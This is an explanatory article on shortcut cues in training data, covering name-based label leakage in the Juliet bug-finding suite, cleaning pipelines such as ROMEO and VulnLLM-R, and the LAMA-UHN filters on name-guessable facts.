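# Shortcut cues in training text: how naming conventions let models cheat, and how preprocessing removes them

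## What is a shortcut cue, and why do names often contain one?

To train a model to spot bugs, a developer collects pieces of code, labels each one as flawed or sound, and adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The intended skill is finding bugs by reading the code, but training rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it, and a dataset often allows easier ways. A shortcut cue is a feature of the text that predicts the right answer in one dataset but is not part of the skill being taught or tested.

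Names are a common source of shortcut cues. People follow shared habits when they name functions, products, tools and children, so a name usually carries some information about the thing it belongs to, and sometimes that information is the answer the model is supposed to work out.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 functions (named, self-contained blocks of code), and 250 of them contain a security flaw. The people who built the dataset followed a naming convention, or shared habit of choosing names, that put the word "bad" in the names of 225 flawed functions and no sound ones. A model that ignores the code and labels a function flawed only when its name contains "bad" would classify those 225 and all 750 sound functions correctly. Its accuracy would be 97.5%, compared with 75% for a model that always answers "sound", and it would miss only the 25 flawed functions with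 ordinary names.

The same model would find no flaws in a company's own code, where nobody labels mistakes in advance and the word "bad" no longer appears in the names. If a quarter of those functions were also flawed, its accuracy would fall to 75%, the same as always answering "not flawed". A test set split off from the original 1,000 functions would not reveal this problem, because its names follow the same convention.

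Shortcut cues differ from label leakage and contamination. Label leakage occurs when the input contains information that gives away the correct answer and would be absent in real use. The word "bad" is both a shortcut cue and a leak. But if most reviews that mention Spielberg in a film-review dataset happen to be positive, his name is a shortcut cue and not a leak, because real reviews mention directors too. The name just predicts the rating less well in other data. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. Renaming the 225 functions would remove the cue from the input, but a model that had memorised the dataset might still match the code to its label.

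### Why training settles on the cue

Training minimises the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, where the loss on one example is −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that uses only the fact that a quarter of the functions are flawed has an average loss of 0.562. A model that reads only the names can assign a 100% chance of a flaw to the 225 functions marked "bad" and a 25 in 775 chance, about 3.2%, to each of the other 775. Its average loss is 0.110, compared with zero for a model that reads the code perfectly.

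So the name alone removes about 80% of the loss. The remaining training pressure to learn anything about bugs comes from 25 functions, which a large model could memorise instead. If all 250 names had contained the word, the shortcut would have fit the data exactly as well as the intended rule.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many failures of this kind as shortcut learning. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. No network could have worked out from the training pictures which rule its designers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues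 add that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature whose predictivity and availability they could vary. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, the networks could prefer it even when it was less predictive. On this account, a word in a function's name is much more available than a missing bounds check, because the word is a fixed string in a predictable place, while noticing the missing check requires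 reading several lines.

A more recent experiment tested the same question on text, using the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. The experimenter took 37 features that a passage either has or lacks and tested them against each other in pairs. For the pair "language" and "code", the training passages were Spanish code, labeled X, and English prose, labeled Y, so either feature alone predicted the label perfectly. The trained model then labeled the two combinations it had not seen, Spanish prose and English code. It labeled the Spanish prose X, which showed that it had learned to use language rather than code.

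The experimenter repeated this for 663 pairs, each in both orientations. Each feature has a single strength, much like a chess rating, and the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the model will follow. When the experimenter fitted the strengths without a given pair and then predicted that pair's winner, the prediction was correct 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning (further training of the whole model). Language was among the strongest features, as was "leetspeak", which means replacing letters with digits. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. Surface features of the text tended to beat features that require some judgement about its meaning.

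Instructions that named the intended feature usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it, so the model's preference is not fixed. The experimenter also added counterexamples, passages in which the stronger feature pointed to the wrong label, and found that their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data. If the same is true of the 1,000 functions, the flawed functions with ordinary names would have more effect in a dataset ten times the size, which would contain 250 of them instead of 25, even though their share would still be 2.5%. This evidence is provisional. Another language model wrote most of the passages, and the experimenter put the chance that the overall story is right at around 80% but thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

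Models that learn from rewards instead of labels show the same weakness. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. The model could search the web or run Python code. The researchers put an irrelevant tag that imitated a web index marker in front of every factual question. After training, putting the same tag in front of school mathematics problems raised the rate of search calls from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy barely differed (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so checking only the final answers would have missed the problem. Code-like tags on the mathematics problems produced no comparable rise in needless Python calls. The researchers think this is because the model had learned the search task well but had made little progress on the mathematics, and a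 model links a cue only to a tool it can already use.

### Measuring a cue on its own

The standard way to check a dataset for cues comes from work on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Nobody should be able to answer from the hypothesis alone.

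In 2018 two groups showed that a simple program could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a basic text classifier on only the hypotheses of SNLI, a large inference dataset from Stanford. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. They did better than guessing the most common label on six of them, and scored 69% on SNLI.

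The cause was how people had written the sentences. SNLI's paid workers saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was false. They knew the label before they wrote each sentence, and they fell into habits. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the false sentence by adding "not". Other workers contradicted a caption by writing that everyone in the scene was asleep.

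A hypothesis-only classifier is one case of a cue-only baseline: a predictor that sees only the suspected cue, so that a high score shows that the cue alone can earn marks. For the bug dataset it would be a classifier that reads function names and nothing else. Poliak and colleagues also give a simple count for finding the words responsible. For a word *w* and a label *l*,

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

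the share of the examples containing the word that carry the label. For "bad" and "flawed" this is 225/225, or 1. In SNLI the word "Nobody" goes with contradiction 93% of the time, as Proebsting and Poliak (2025) report in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*.

That later study gave SNLI's original instructions to three language models instead of paid workers. The cues got stronger, with hypothesis-only classifiers scoring 86% to 96% on the machine-written data, compared with 72% for the same type of classifier on SNLI. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. The study also found little overlap in wording between the new sentences and the SNLI originals, which is evidence against copying. A dataset can therefore contain many shortcut cues that don't come from contamination.

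A high cue-only score shows that a model could use the cue, but a model given the full input may not. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that hypothesis-only classifiers had labeled correctly and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models given both sentences could still use the context, even against a strong cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data. Finding out whether a particular model uses the cue requires changing the cue itself. For names, the renaming test does this by scoring the model on the same items before and after changing only the names.

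### Why names are prone to this

Identifiers, the names of functions, variables, classes and files, make up about 70% of the tokens in source code, according to a count cited in *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014). They also summarise the code. A programmer who calls a function `parse_date` is telling the next reader what it does, and a model is often right to use that hint. Names are harder to deal with than an irrelevant tag because the same name can give away the answer in one task and be necessary information in another.

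People choosing names independently, though, agree less often than one might expect. *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson et al., 2021) asked developers to name the same things and estimated the chance that two of them would choose the same name. This chance is Σ*pᵢ*², where *pᵢ* is the share of developers who chose name *i*. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) repeated the exercise and found a median chance of only 6.0%. A cue as strong as "bad" therefore needs something that makes names consistent, such as a written convention, a script that generates them, or a single team that names everything.

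The people who name things in a dataset may also be the people who label them. In the Juliet suite, a collection of small test programs with planted flaws, the names of the flawed functions mark them as flawed. Like the SNLI workers, the suite's developers knew the answer as they wrote.

Name cues also appear in code that nobody wrote for a dataset. Lopatkin, Mitrofanov and colleagues (2026, *MOLOT System Card*) set out to improve an existing detector of malicious software packages and found that it relied on keywords in function names instead of on what the code did. With names in the input, its F1 score (which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious packages caught, and runs from 0 to 1) was 1.00 for JavaScript and 0.97 for Python. Their first version without names scored 0.948 and 0.885. They warn that the figures are not directly comparable, and they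 switched from classifying whole packages to classifying single files, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the names helped.

A cue can also be a category of names rather than one particular name. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added a sentence to short texts saying that the author had written them in a certain country or city, and they used countries more often in more excited texts. BERT, an older language model, learned the link between the kind of place and emotion. It scored 91.5% on test texts whose place names had never appeared in training, but 33.7% when the researchers reversed the link. A blacklist of the training names would have missed the new place names. Geirhos and colleagues describe a related case in hiring, where removing applicants' names did not stop an Amazon screening tool from favouring men, because it could infer gender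 from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

Preprocessing can counter name cues through renaming, masking or filtering. Renaming changes names throughout an example without changing its structure or behaviour, so a function with "bad" in its name gets a new one both in its definition and wherever other code calls it. Masking replaces names in some or all training examples with random strings or placeholders, which are neutral tokens such as `var1`, `@entity3` or `function_01`. Filtering deletes whole examples whose names reveal the answer, which in the bug dataset would mean losing 225 of the 250 flawed functions. Filtering can also create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" would make "no" a sign that the answer is something else.

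## How did function names reveal the answers in a bug-finding dataset?

The Juliet test suite has the same problem as the 1,000 functions in the worked example, on a much larger scale. The Center for Assured Software at the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the suite, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes it. It has a Java edition and a C and C++ edition. The C and C++ edition contains 64,099 test cases, according to *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026). These cover 118 types of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each type a number. CWE-401 is a memory leak, and CWE-78 is OS command injection, where outside input becomes part of a system command the program runs.

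### A convention that helped testers

The NSA built the Juliet suite to test static analysers, which look for bugs in code without running it. *LeakGuard* (2025) used it to compare its own memory-leak detector with established analysers on the CWE-401 test cases.

Each test case contains a flawed version of some code and one or more sound versions, and the names show the tester which is which. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) gives an example in which the flawed function is named `CWE78_OS_Command_Injection__wchar_t_file_w32_execv_53_bad`. It reads text from a file at a point marked with the comment "POTENTIAL FLAW". The sound function, `goodG2B`, uses a fixed string instead, below a comment that starts with "FIX". "G2B" stands for "good to bad", because data from a safe source goes into the same risky operation. The file names also include the weakness number.

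These names let a script mark thousands of an analyser's results, counting a warning inside a "bad" function as a correct detection and one inside a "good" function as a false alarm. Static analysers mostly apply rules about what the code does, so renaming a function would not normally change their warnings.

Juliet also repeats each flaw in many settings, called flow variants. In the simplest variant, the flawed code runs straight from top to bottom. Other variants put it behind an `if` statement, or split it between functions in different files, to test whether an analyser can still follow it.

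### When the names became the labels

Juliet was also attractive as training data. Arasteh and Hauser (2025) point out in *When Machine Learning Meets Vulnerability Discovery* that it is easy to compile, covers more than a hundred types of flaw and has flawed and sound versions of each program. Its labels are reliable too, because the flaws are deliberate.

Researchers often took those labels directly from the names. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to map source code to software vulnerability using code-as-a-graph*, extracted about 200,000 functions from the suite, almost 25% of them flawed. They labeled functions with a "bad" tag as flawed and those with a "good" tag as sound. Manuel, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reverse Engineering*, used the same rule for functions from the larger NIST collection that includes Juliet, and also used a script to read the weakness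 number from the name.

Leaving the names in the input causes label leakage, because the model is trained on the same words that were used to assign the labels. A cue-only baseline that searched for "bad" would score 100%, because it would apply the same rule as the labeling script. Unlike the worked example, this data has no flawed functions with ordinary names.

Both groups removed the names before training. Suneja and colleagues replaced every identifier with the same token, "ID". Their model took each function as a graph, so the connections still showed which uses belonged to the same variable. Manuel and colleagues compiled the code with an option that strips function and variable names.

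### How ROMEO removes the names

Brust, Sonnekalb and Gruner (2021), in *ROMEO*, built a cleaned version of Juliet for finding flaws in compiled programs. They treated preventing label leakage as one of their design goals, and their pipeline deals with several clues besides the names:

1. They delete 18 empty functions, `good1` to `good9` and `bad1` to `bad9`, from a support file. Otherwise these would end up in every program and look like examples.
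2. They compile each test case on Linux, which discards the comments. This leaves 41,812 test cases and 91 types of flaw, because the rest of the suite needs Windows.
3. They convert the machine code into assembly language, a readable list of the processor's instructions.
4. They give every local symbol, meaning a name that belongs to the test case itself, a random name between `lc000` and `lc999`. The new name is the same wherever the symbol appears in that test case.
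5. They keep global symbols, such as the names of standard library functions.
6. They add context to each function, which means the text of every function it refers to, every function those refer to, and so on.
7. They remove functions that would give away the label, delete exact duplicates, and randomly assign 80% of the examples to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing.

The library function `memcpy` shows why global symbols stay. It copies a block of memory without checking that the destination is large enough, so detecting buffer overflows requires identifying where a program calls it. The name is the same in flawed code, sound code and real software, so it helps the model do the intended task without giving away the label.

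### Why the surrounding code also leaked

Even with random names, the structure of some flow variants revealed the answer. In these variants, the main sound function does little except call other functions, while the main flawed function contains its own code. A model could tell the two apart by checking whether any context followed, without reading it.

Brust and colleagues dealt with this by removing the main sound function from every test case and keeping the secondary sound functions, which contain the repaired code. They also removed flawed functions from the context of sound ones, and vice versa.

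Leaving out all context would have been simpler but would have removed evidence the task needs. For example, one function may read an unsafe value and pass it to another that uses it without a check, and neither function looks clearly flawed alone. The researchers trained CodeBERT, a language model for code, on the dataset with and without context. The table shows its overall accuracy and its accuracy on three flow variants.

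| Test functions | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Data passes by reference to a function in another file | 99.2% | 66.2% |
| Data returns from one function to another in the same file | 98.6% | 65.7% |
| A fixed `if` condition controls the flaw | 99.1% | 99.1% |

Always answering "sound" would score about 74% on the whole dataset. Context raised the F1 score from 81.9% to 94.0%. The gains were largest where the flaw spans several functions and close to zero where one function contains everything. We would expect this pattern if the model used the context to follow the data, but it doesn't prove that the context was free of clues. A clue in the way functions call each other would also help most in the variants with several functions.

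### A leakage check with nothing left to find

Brust and colleagues then looked for leaks they might have missed. They used CWE-546, the category for suspicious comments, such as a programmer's note that code is broken or unfinished. Compilation removes all comments, so the flawed and sound examples in this category no longer differ in any way that matters. A model that could still tell them apart would have to be using a leak.

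The test set had 31 examples from this category, 6 flawed and 25 sound. Always answering "sound" would get 25 right (80.6%). The trained model got 24 right (77.4%), which the researchers called a strong indication that it was not exploiting any leak.

The result rules out an obvious leak in this category. If the word "bad" had survived in some form, the model should have scored close to 100%, as it did on most of the dataset. But the gap between 77.4% and 80.6% is one example out of 31. With so few examples, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from roughly 60% to 89%, so the check could easily miss a weaker leak.

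Accuracy is also a poor measure for this purpose. A model gets 24 of the 31 examples right if it misses all six flawed ones and raises one false alarm, or if it catches all six and raises seven false alarms. The second result would be good evidence of a leak, because a random pick of 13 examples would include all six flawed ones only about once in 430 attempts. The share of flawed examples caught and the number of false alarms would distinguish these cases, but Brust and colleagues report only the accuracy.

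A check on one category also can't show that the others are free of clues. CWE-546 supplies about 0.2% of the test examples, and a clue that arises only when data moves between files, or only in memory errors, might never appear in it. The check is still a useful idea, but it would be more convincing with more examples from several categories. Researchers could create these by deleting the lines that differ between the flawed and sound versions, then test whether the model still guesses the label.

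Cleaning can also create such unanswerable items by accident. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2024) describes a cleaned version of Juliet's Java edition. The researchers removed all comments because they explained the flaws, and renamed every file, class, function and variable whose name contained a hint. The original Java edition includes CWE-546, the category for suspicious comments. If any CWE-546 examples stay in a comment-free test, a model would be marked wrong for failing to flag comments that had been removed.

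### Cleaning source code without compiling it

Compilation is not an option for a model meant to read source code. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to write out an analysis of a piece of code before deciding whether it is flawed. Juliet was one of their six data sources.

They begin by separating the flawed and sound versions. In the C and C++ files, markers tell the compiler which blocks to include, and the researchers use the same markers to delete one version and keep the other. They then:

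- delete all comments;
- replace function names that contain words such as "good" or "bad" with random names;
- delete other giveaways, including CWE numbers and the words "good" and "bad" in variables and printed messages;
- give every namespace, a label that groups related code, the same fixed name.

The Java files need slightly different steps. The researchers find the "good" functions by name and delete them, which leaves the flawed version. They remove comments and package declarations, then replace any class, method or variable name containing "cwe", "good", "bad" or "G2B" with a random seven-character string. They do the same to the text in output statements.

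This method changes fewer names than ROMEO does. A variable called `dataBuffer` keeps its name, which tells the model something useful about its contents. But the method works only if the list of telltale words is complete, and those words vary by dataset. *Prompt-Enhanced Software Vulnerability Detection Using ChatGPT* (2023) reports replacing "VULN", "PATCHED", "good" and "bad" with "func". It also reports filtering out Java functions that called other classes, because the class names revealed the type of flaw.

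Filtering code with a list of words can't remove clues in its structure. Juliet has about three sound functions for every flawed one, judging by figures from Suneja and colleagues, because a test case often has several "good" functions and one "bad" one. A cleaned file with several randomly named functions might therefore be more likely to be sound. A model could learn that pattern without understanding any of the functions.

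Nie and colleagues found that the choice of bug-free examples could also create a shortcut. At first they used only repaired versions of flawed functions, which often differed from the originals by a few lines or a single added check. The model could easily learn these small differences instead of how to judge code in general, so the researchers added ordinary functions that were not repairs. Their experiments on the main parts of the training method did not test the name cleaning, so its effect on the model's scores is unknown.

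### How stripping names creates duplicates

Two functions in Juliet may contain the same instructions and differ only in their names. Replacing both names with the same placeholder removes the clue they gave but makes the functions identical. If one copy is then in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can classify the test copy by memorizing the training copy.

The risk rises quickly with the number of copies. Suppose a text appears *k* times and each copy independently has an 80% chance of going into the training set. The chance that a copy in the test set has at least one twin in the training set is

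1 − 0.2^(*k* − 1).

This is 80% for two copies and 96% for three.

Brust and colleagues report that 90.2% of an earlier version of Juliet, prepared by Russell and colleagues, was duplicates. That version removed most fixed values and identifiers to keep the vocabulary small. It also kept the main sound functions, which are nearly all alike, and left out context. ROMEO's duplicate rate was 9.7% without context and 2.6% with it. Context lowers the rate because functions that look the same often call different code. The treatment of names is therefore only one of several choices that explain the difference from 90.2%.

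The 2.6% may also be too low. Brust and colleagues count two examples as duplicates only when their text is identical, including the random names. As they describe the method, two functions with the same instructions would count as different if one were named `lc188` and the other `lc383`. Numbering the names in order of appearance before comparing the examples would expose such copies.

Near-duplicates are another problem because Juliet wraps the same flaw in many flow variants. The training set in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) has about 3,100 samples with only the simplest variant and about 70,700 with all of them, roughly 23 times as many samples built around the same flaws.

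A random split will put some versions of a flaw in the training set and others in the test set. Keeping all versions together would prevent this, but Brust and colleagues chose a random split so they could compare their results with earlier work. Their 96.9% therefore measures performance on programs that closely resemble the training data. Nie and colleagues used a stricter rule, removing any sample that shared 20 consecutive tokens (words, symbols or pieces of them) with another sample, both within each set and between the training and test sets.

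Duplicates are also common in other bug-finding datasets. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites a study of widely used datasets in which between 17% and 99% of the samples were duplicates.

### How much did the names help?

No published study appears to have scored the same model on Juliet with and without the function names while holding everything else fixed. The way researchers made the labels shows that the names reveal the answers, but the effect on any particular model's score is unclear.

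Hussain, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closest in *VulBinLLM*. They set out to measure how well language models find flaws in compiled Juliet programs with and without their names, but their results table covers only the programs without names.

Manuel and colleagues compared original source code with code reconstructed from compiled programs. GPT-4's F1 score for identifying the type of flaw fell from 0.75 to 0.67, and Gemini's fell from 0.68 to 0.54. Names can't account for the whole drop, because compilation also removes comments, data types and much of the code's structure. Part of the drop may also come from losing legitimate information, such as a helpful variable name.

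Even with the names removed, Juliet is not a good substitute for real software. Arasteh and Hauser trained two detectors on compiled Juliet programs, represented as graphs of operations, and tested them on 24 flawed functions from Debian, a version of Linux. The detector that learned from whole functions found 2 of the flaws, while the one that looked only at code relevant to a possible flaw found 17. Juliet's functions are much smaller than most real ones, so a model trained on whole functions may struggle with the extra code. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a model can fail outside Juliet for reasons unrelated to names.

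### Do studies from 2026 remove the names?

Cleaning practices still vary. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* describes a thorough process in which a program that analyses the code's structure replaces telltale function names with neutral ones. The researchers also strip all comments, including the "FLAW" and "FIX" hints, and remove the code that runs the tests.

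In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, Wang (2026) tested language models on 262 Juliet functions, 132 flawed and 130 sound. The paper does not mention renaming anything or removing comments. Three instances of one model, each with different instructions, examined every function, and a smaller model checked their reports. The system caught all 132 flawed functions, but it also flagged 119 of the 130 sound ones before the final check and 78 after it.

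So many false alarms suggest that the models did not rely on the word "good", since a model that relied on it would have cleared every sound function. Wang may also have removed the names without saying so. The system also identified the correct type of flaw every time, and for this result it matters more whether the names were removed. If they still contained their CWE numbers, the models could have copied the answer. Pooling the suggestions from three reports would also have made a match more likely.

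Korda and Evron, who work for a security company, decided not to use Juliet. They argue that its file names reveal the type of flaw and that the suite is probably in the training data of current language models. Renaming fixes only the first problem. Korda and Evron instead ran their tool on widely used open-source projects to look for flaws that nobody had reported. This avoids Juliet's naming convention and makes memorised answers much less useful. But nobody knows how many flaws those projects contain, so they can't tell what share the tool missed.

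## How do the names of people and products let a model guess facts?

Suppose a quiz contestant says that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French. The answer is correct, but Jean is a typical French name, so the contestant may have guessed. The next question is about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and the contestant says "Italian". This mistake suggests that the contestant was guessing from the name both times.

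In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) tested BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, on the native languages of five French-speaking actors. BERT predicted French for Marais, Italian for Ceccaldi, and Albanian, Spanish and English for the other three.

Parents tend to choose names that are common in their own language, and companies often put their own name on their products. Unlike the developers of Juliet, they don't choose names to mark the answers. Guessing from a name therefore works fairly well outside the dataset too, so the name is a shortcut cue but not a leak.

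### A test that mixed knowledge with guessing

The questions about actors come from LAMA (Language Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to measure how many facts a model picks up from ordinary training text. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, "born in" and Florence. A fixed template for each relation turns the fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks about 21,000 single words as candidates for the gap and earns a point if the correct word comes first. The overall score averages these points within each relation and then across relations.

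The largest part of LAMA has about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations. The larger version of BERT scored 32.3% on it, close to the 33.8% scored by a system that extracted facts from sentences known to contain them. A program that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for the relation would have scored 22.0%.

Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the gap in a sentence, so a lucky guess scored the same as a remembered fact. They warned that BERT's good results did not mean it was right for the right reasons, since it might have learned which words tend to occur together.

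Renaming can't solve this problem in LAMA. Some reading tests replace the names of people in a document with placeholders, but LAMA provides no document, so without the name nobody could tell which person a question is about.

### How LAMA-UHN removed the helpful names

Poerner and colleagues instead deleted questions whose names made the answer too easy to guess from the parts of LAMA that cover facts about people, places, organisations and products. They called the result LAMA-UHN, for "UnHelpful Names".

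The first filter looks for the answer inside the subject's name:

1. Compare the correct answer with the subject's name, ignoring capital letters.
2. Delete the question if the name contains the answer.

The filter removes questions such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___", where the product's name contains the answer, Fiat. It deleted 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

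The second filter covers people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death. For a question about Jean Marais's native language, it works as follows:

1. Split the name at the space, into "Jean" and "Marais".
2. Give BERT the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then the same sentence with "Marais". For other relations, replace "language" with "city" or "country".
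3. Delete the question if the correct answer is among BERT's top three for either part of the name.

This filter deleted 58% of the questions about native languages, including one about Tommy Nilsson, whose surname BERT associated with Swedish. Together, the two filters reduced the test from 39,566 questions to 32,037.

### What the scores show

The smaller version of BERT scored 29.2% on the original questions, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both filters. This drop alone doesn't prove that BERT relied on names, because the deleted questions might have been easier for other reasons.

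Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that replaced the name in the input with an entity vector, a list of numbers that represents one particular person or thing. The vectors came from Wikipedia's text and links, and a simple mathematical mapping converted them into a form BERT could use. This version scored 29.1%, 29.2% and 28.2% on the same three sets of questions. It matched BERT on the first set, but its score barely fell on the other two, so most of BERT's drop came from losing helpful names.

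The overall averages hide large differences between relations:

| Questions | BERT, all | BERT, filtered | Vector variant, all | Vector variant, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over relations | 29.2% | 20.2% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| Manufacturer | 85.6% | 31.4% | 41.6% | 42.9% |
| Native language | 72.2% | 45.8% | 85.8% | 81.9% |
| Place of birth (largest set) | 14.9% | 5.9% | 16.2% | 9.4% |

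On questions about a product's manufacturer, BERT was far ahead when the product's name often contained the answer, but it fell behind once the questions with such names were removed.

The results for places of birth are harder to interpret because the vector variant's score also fell sharply. Judging from the scores and question counts, it answered about half of the deleted questions correctly, compared with 9.4% of those that remained, so the deleted questions were much easier even without the name. One likely reason is that the filter deletes a question only if BERT suggests the right city, and BERT probably suggests large, well-known cities more often. The vectors may also contain traces of the names, since they were partly learned from text about each person. The variant also used the name itself for about 6% of LAMA's questions, which had no vector.

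### The cost of deleting questions

Filtering out questions that a model could guess from a name also removes questions that it could answer from knowledge. A model may have read many times that Jean Marais spoke French, but LAMA-UHN leaves out the question about his language. A low score on the remaining questions doesn't mean that the model guessed the answers to the deleted ones.

The filters also change the mix of questions. Only 191 of the 982 manufacturer questions remain, all about products whose names don't include the maker's. Because LAMA averages across relations, these 191 questions count as much towards the final score as the 949 about which instrument a musician plays.

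Some names that hint at the answer pass both filters. One LAMA question asks for the original language of the film *Mon oncle Benjamin*. The title is in French, but neither filter would delete the question, because the title doesn't contain the word "French" and the second filter checks only the names of people.

The second filter also depends on BERT's associations, so it is imperfect for testing other models. Another model might link a surname to Sweden when BERT does not, and could then guess the answers to questions that the filter left in. The filter might also remove questions that the other model could not have guessed.

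### Later uses of the filters

LAMA-UHN dates from an early period of language models, but researchers used it for several years. In *BERT-kNN*, Kassner and Schütze (2020) combined BERT with a search through Wikipedia. The combined system fell from 39.4% on LAMA to 34.8% on LAMA-UHN, while BERT alone fell from 27.7% to 20.6%. Looking up facts therefore made the system less dependent on easy questions.

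Kassner and Schütze also tested BERT on facts from Wikipedia pages created in 2020, after its training. It still got 18.8% right, which is a rough estimate of how often it can guess correctly. The estimate may be a little high, because a new page can describe an old fact that was already in BERT's training text.

*A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists scores on LAMA and LAMA-UHN for several models designed to store more facts. All of them did worse on LAMA-UHN. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) expanded LAMA-UHN into a larger test called MyriadLAMA.

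In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues re-examined 1,209 facts that the language model GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. Earlier researchers had used these facts to study how models recall facts. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on surface cues. In a separate count, they found 365 facts that were probably too obscure for the model to have memorised.

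Their method, PRISM, builds a separate dataset for each model, because models differ in both their associations and the facts they have memorised. It applies both LAMA-UHN filters and a third that checks whether the question's wording suggests the answer without the name. To collect examples of guessing from names, the researchers invented people. A model can't have memorised where an invented person was born, so a confident answer must come from something else, such as the sound of the name. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question.

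PRISM also showed that guessing and remembering look different inside a model. When a model recalled an exact fact, layers in the middle of the network were important, as earlier studies had found. When it relied on surface cues, late layers at the last word of the prompt were critical. Studies that treat every correct answer as a recalled fact can therefore mix the two processes.

### When a leaked email address is only a guess

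Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that when a model appears to leak someone's email address or phone number, it has in many cases reconstructed the detail from cues in the prompt. Privacy researchers have often taken a correct answer as evidence that the model memorised the detail from its training data.

They propose a stricter standard called cue-resistant memorisation. Under this standard, reproducing a detail counts as evidence of memorisation only if the prompt contains little of the detail already. They measure the overlap between a detail *s* and a prompt *p* as

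c(*s*, *p*) = length of the longest string of characters that *s* and *p* share / length of *s*.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the calculation ignores capital letters, spaces and punctuation. For email addresses, Luo and colleagues score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, excluding endings such as ".com". They then average the two scores, weighted by length. The final measure is the share of details that the model reproduces exactly, counting only those whose overlap is below a chosen threshold.

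Suppose a prompt reads "Tom Reed's address is tom.reed@northgate.example. Maria Keller's address is". Tom's address shows the company's naming convention, so a model can work out `maria.keller@northgate.example` without having seen it. The table shows the score for this address and for two others Maria might have had.

| Maria's real address | Overlap before @ | Overlap after @ | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
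| `maria.keller@northgate.example` | 11 of 11 characters | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| `mkeller@northgate.example` | 6 of 7 | 9 of 9 | 0.94 |
| `finch72@northgate.example` | 1 of 7 | 9 of 9 | 0.63 |

The first address would be poor evidence of memorisation. The third would be strong evidence, because nothing in the prompt suggests "finch72". But the prompt contains the company's name, so the third address still scores above 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 would exclude it. A strict threshold can therefore discard memorised addresses along with guessed ones.

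### The tests across 32 languages

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). All three learned from a public collection of web text, so the researchers could check which details had been in the training data. They collected names with matching email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, then tried several ways to extract these details from the models.

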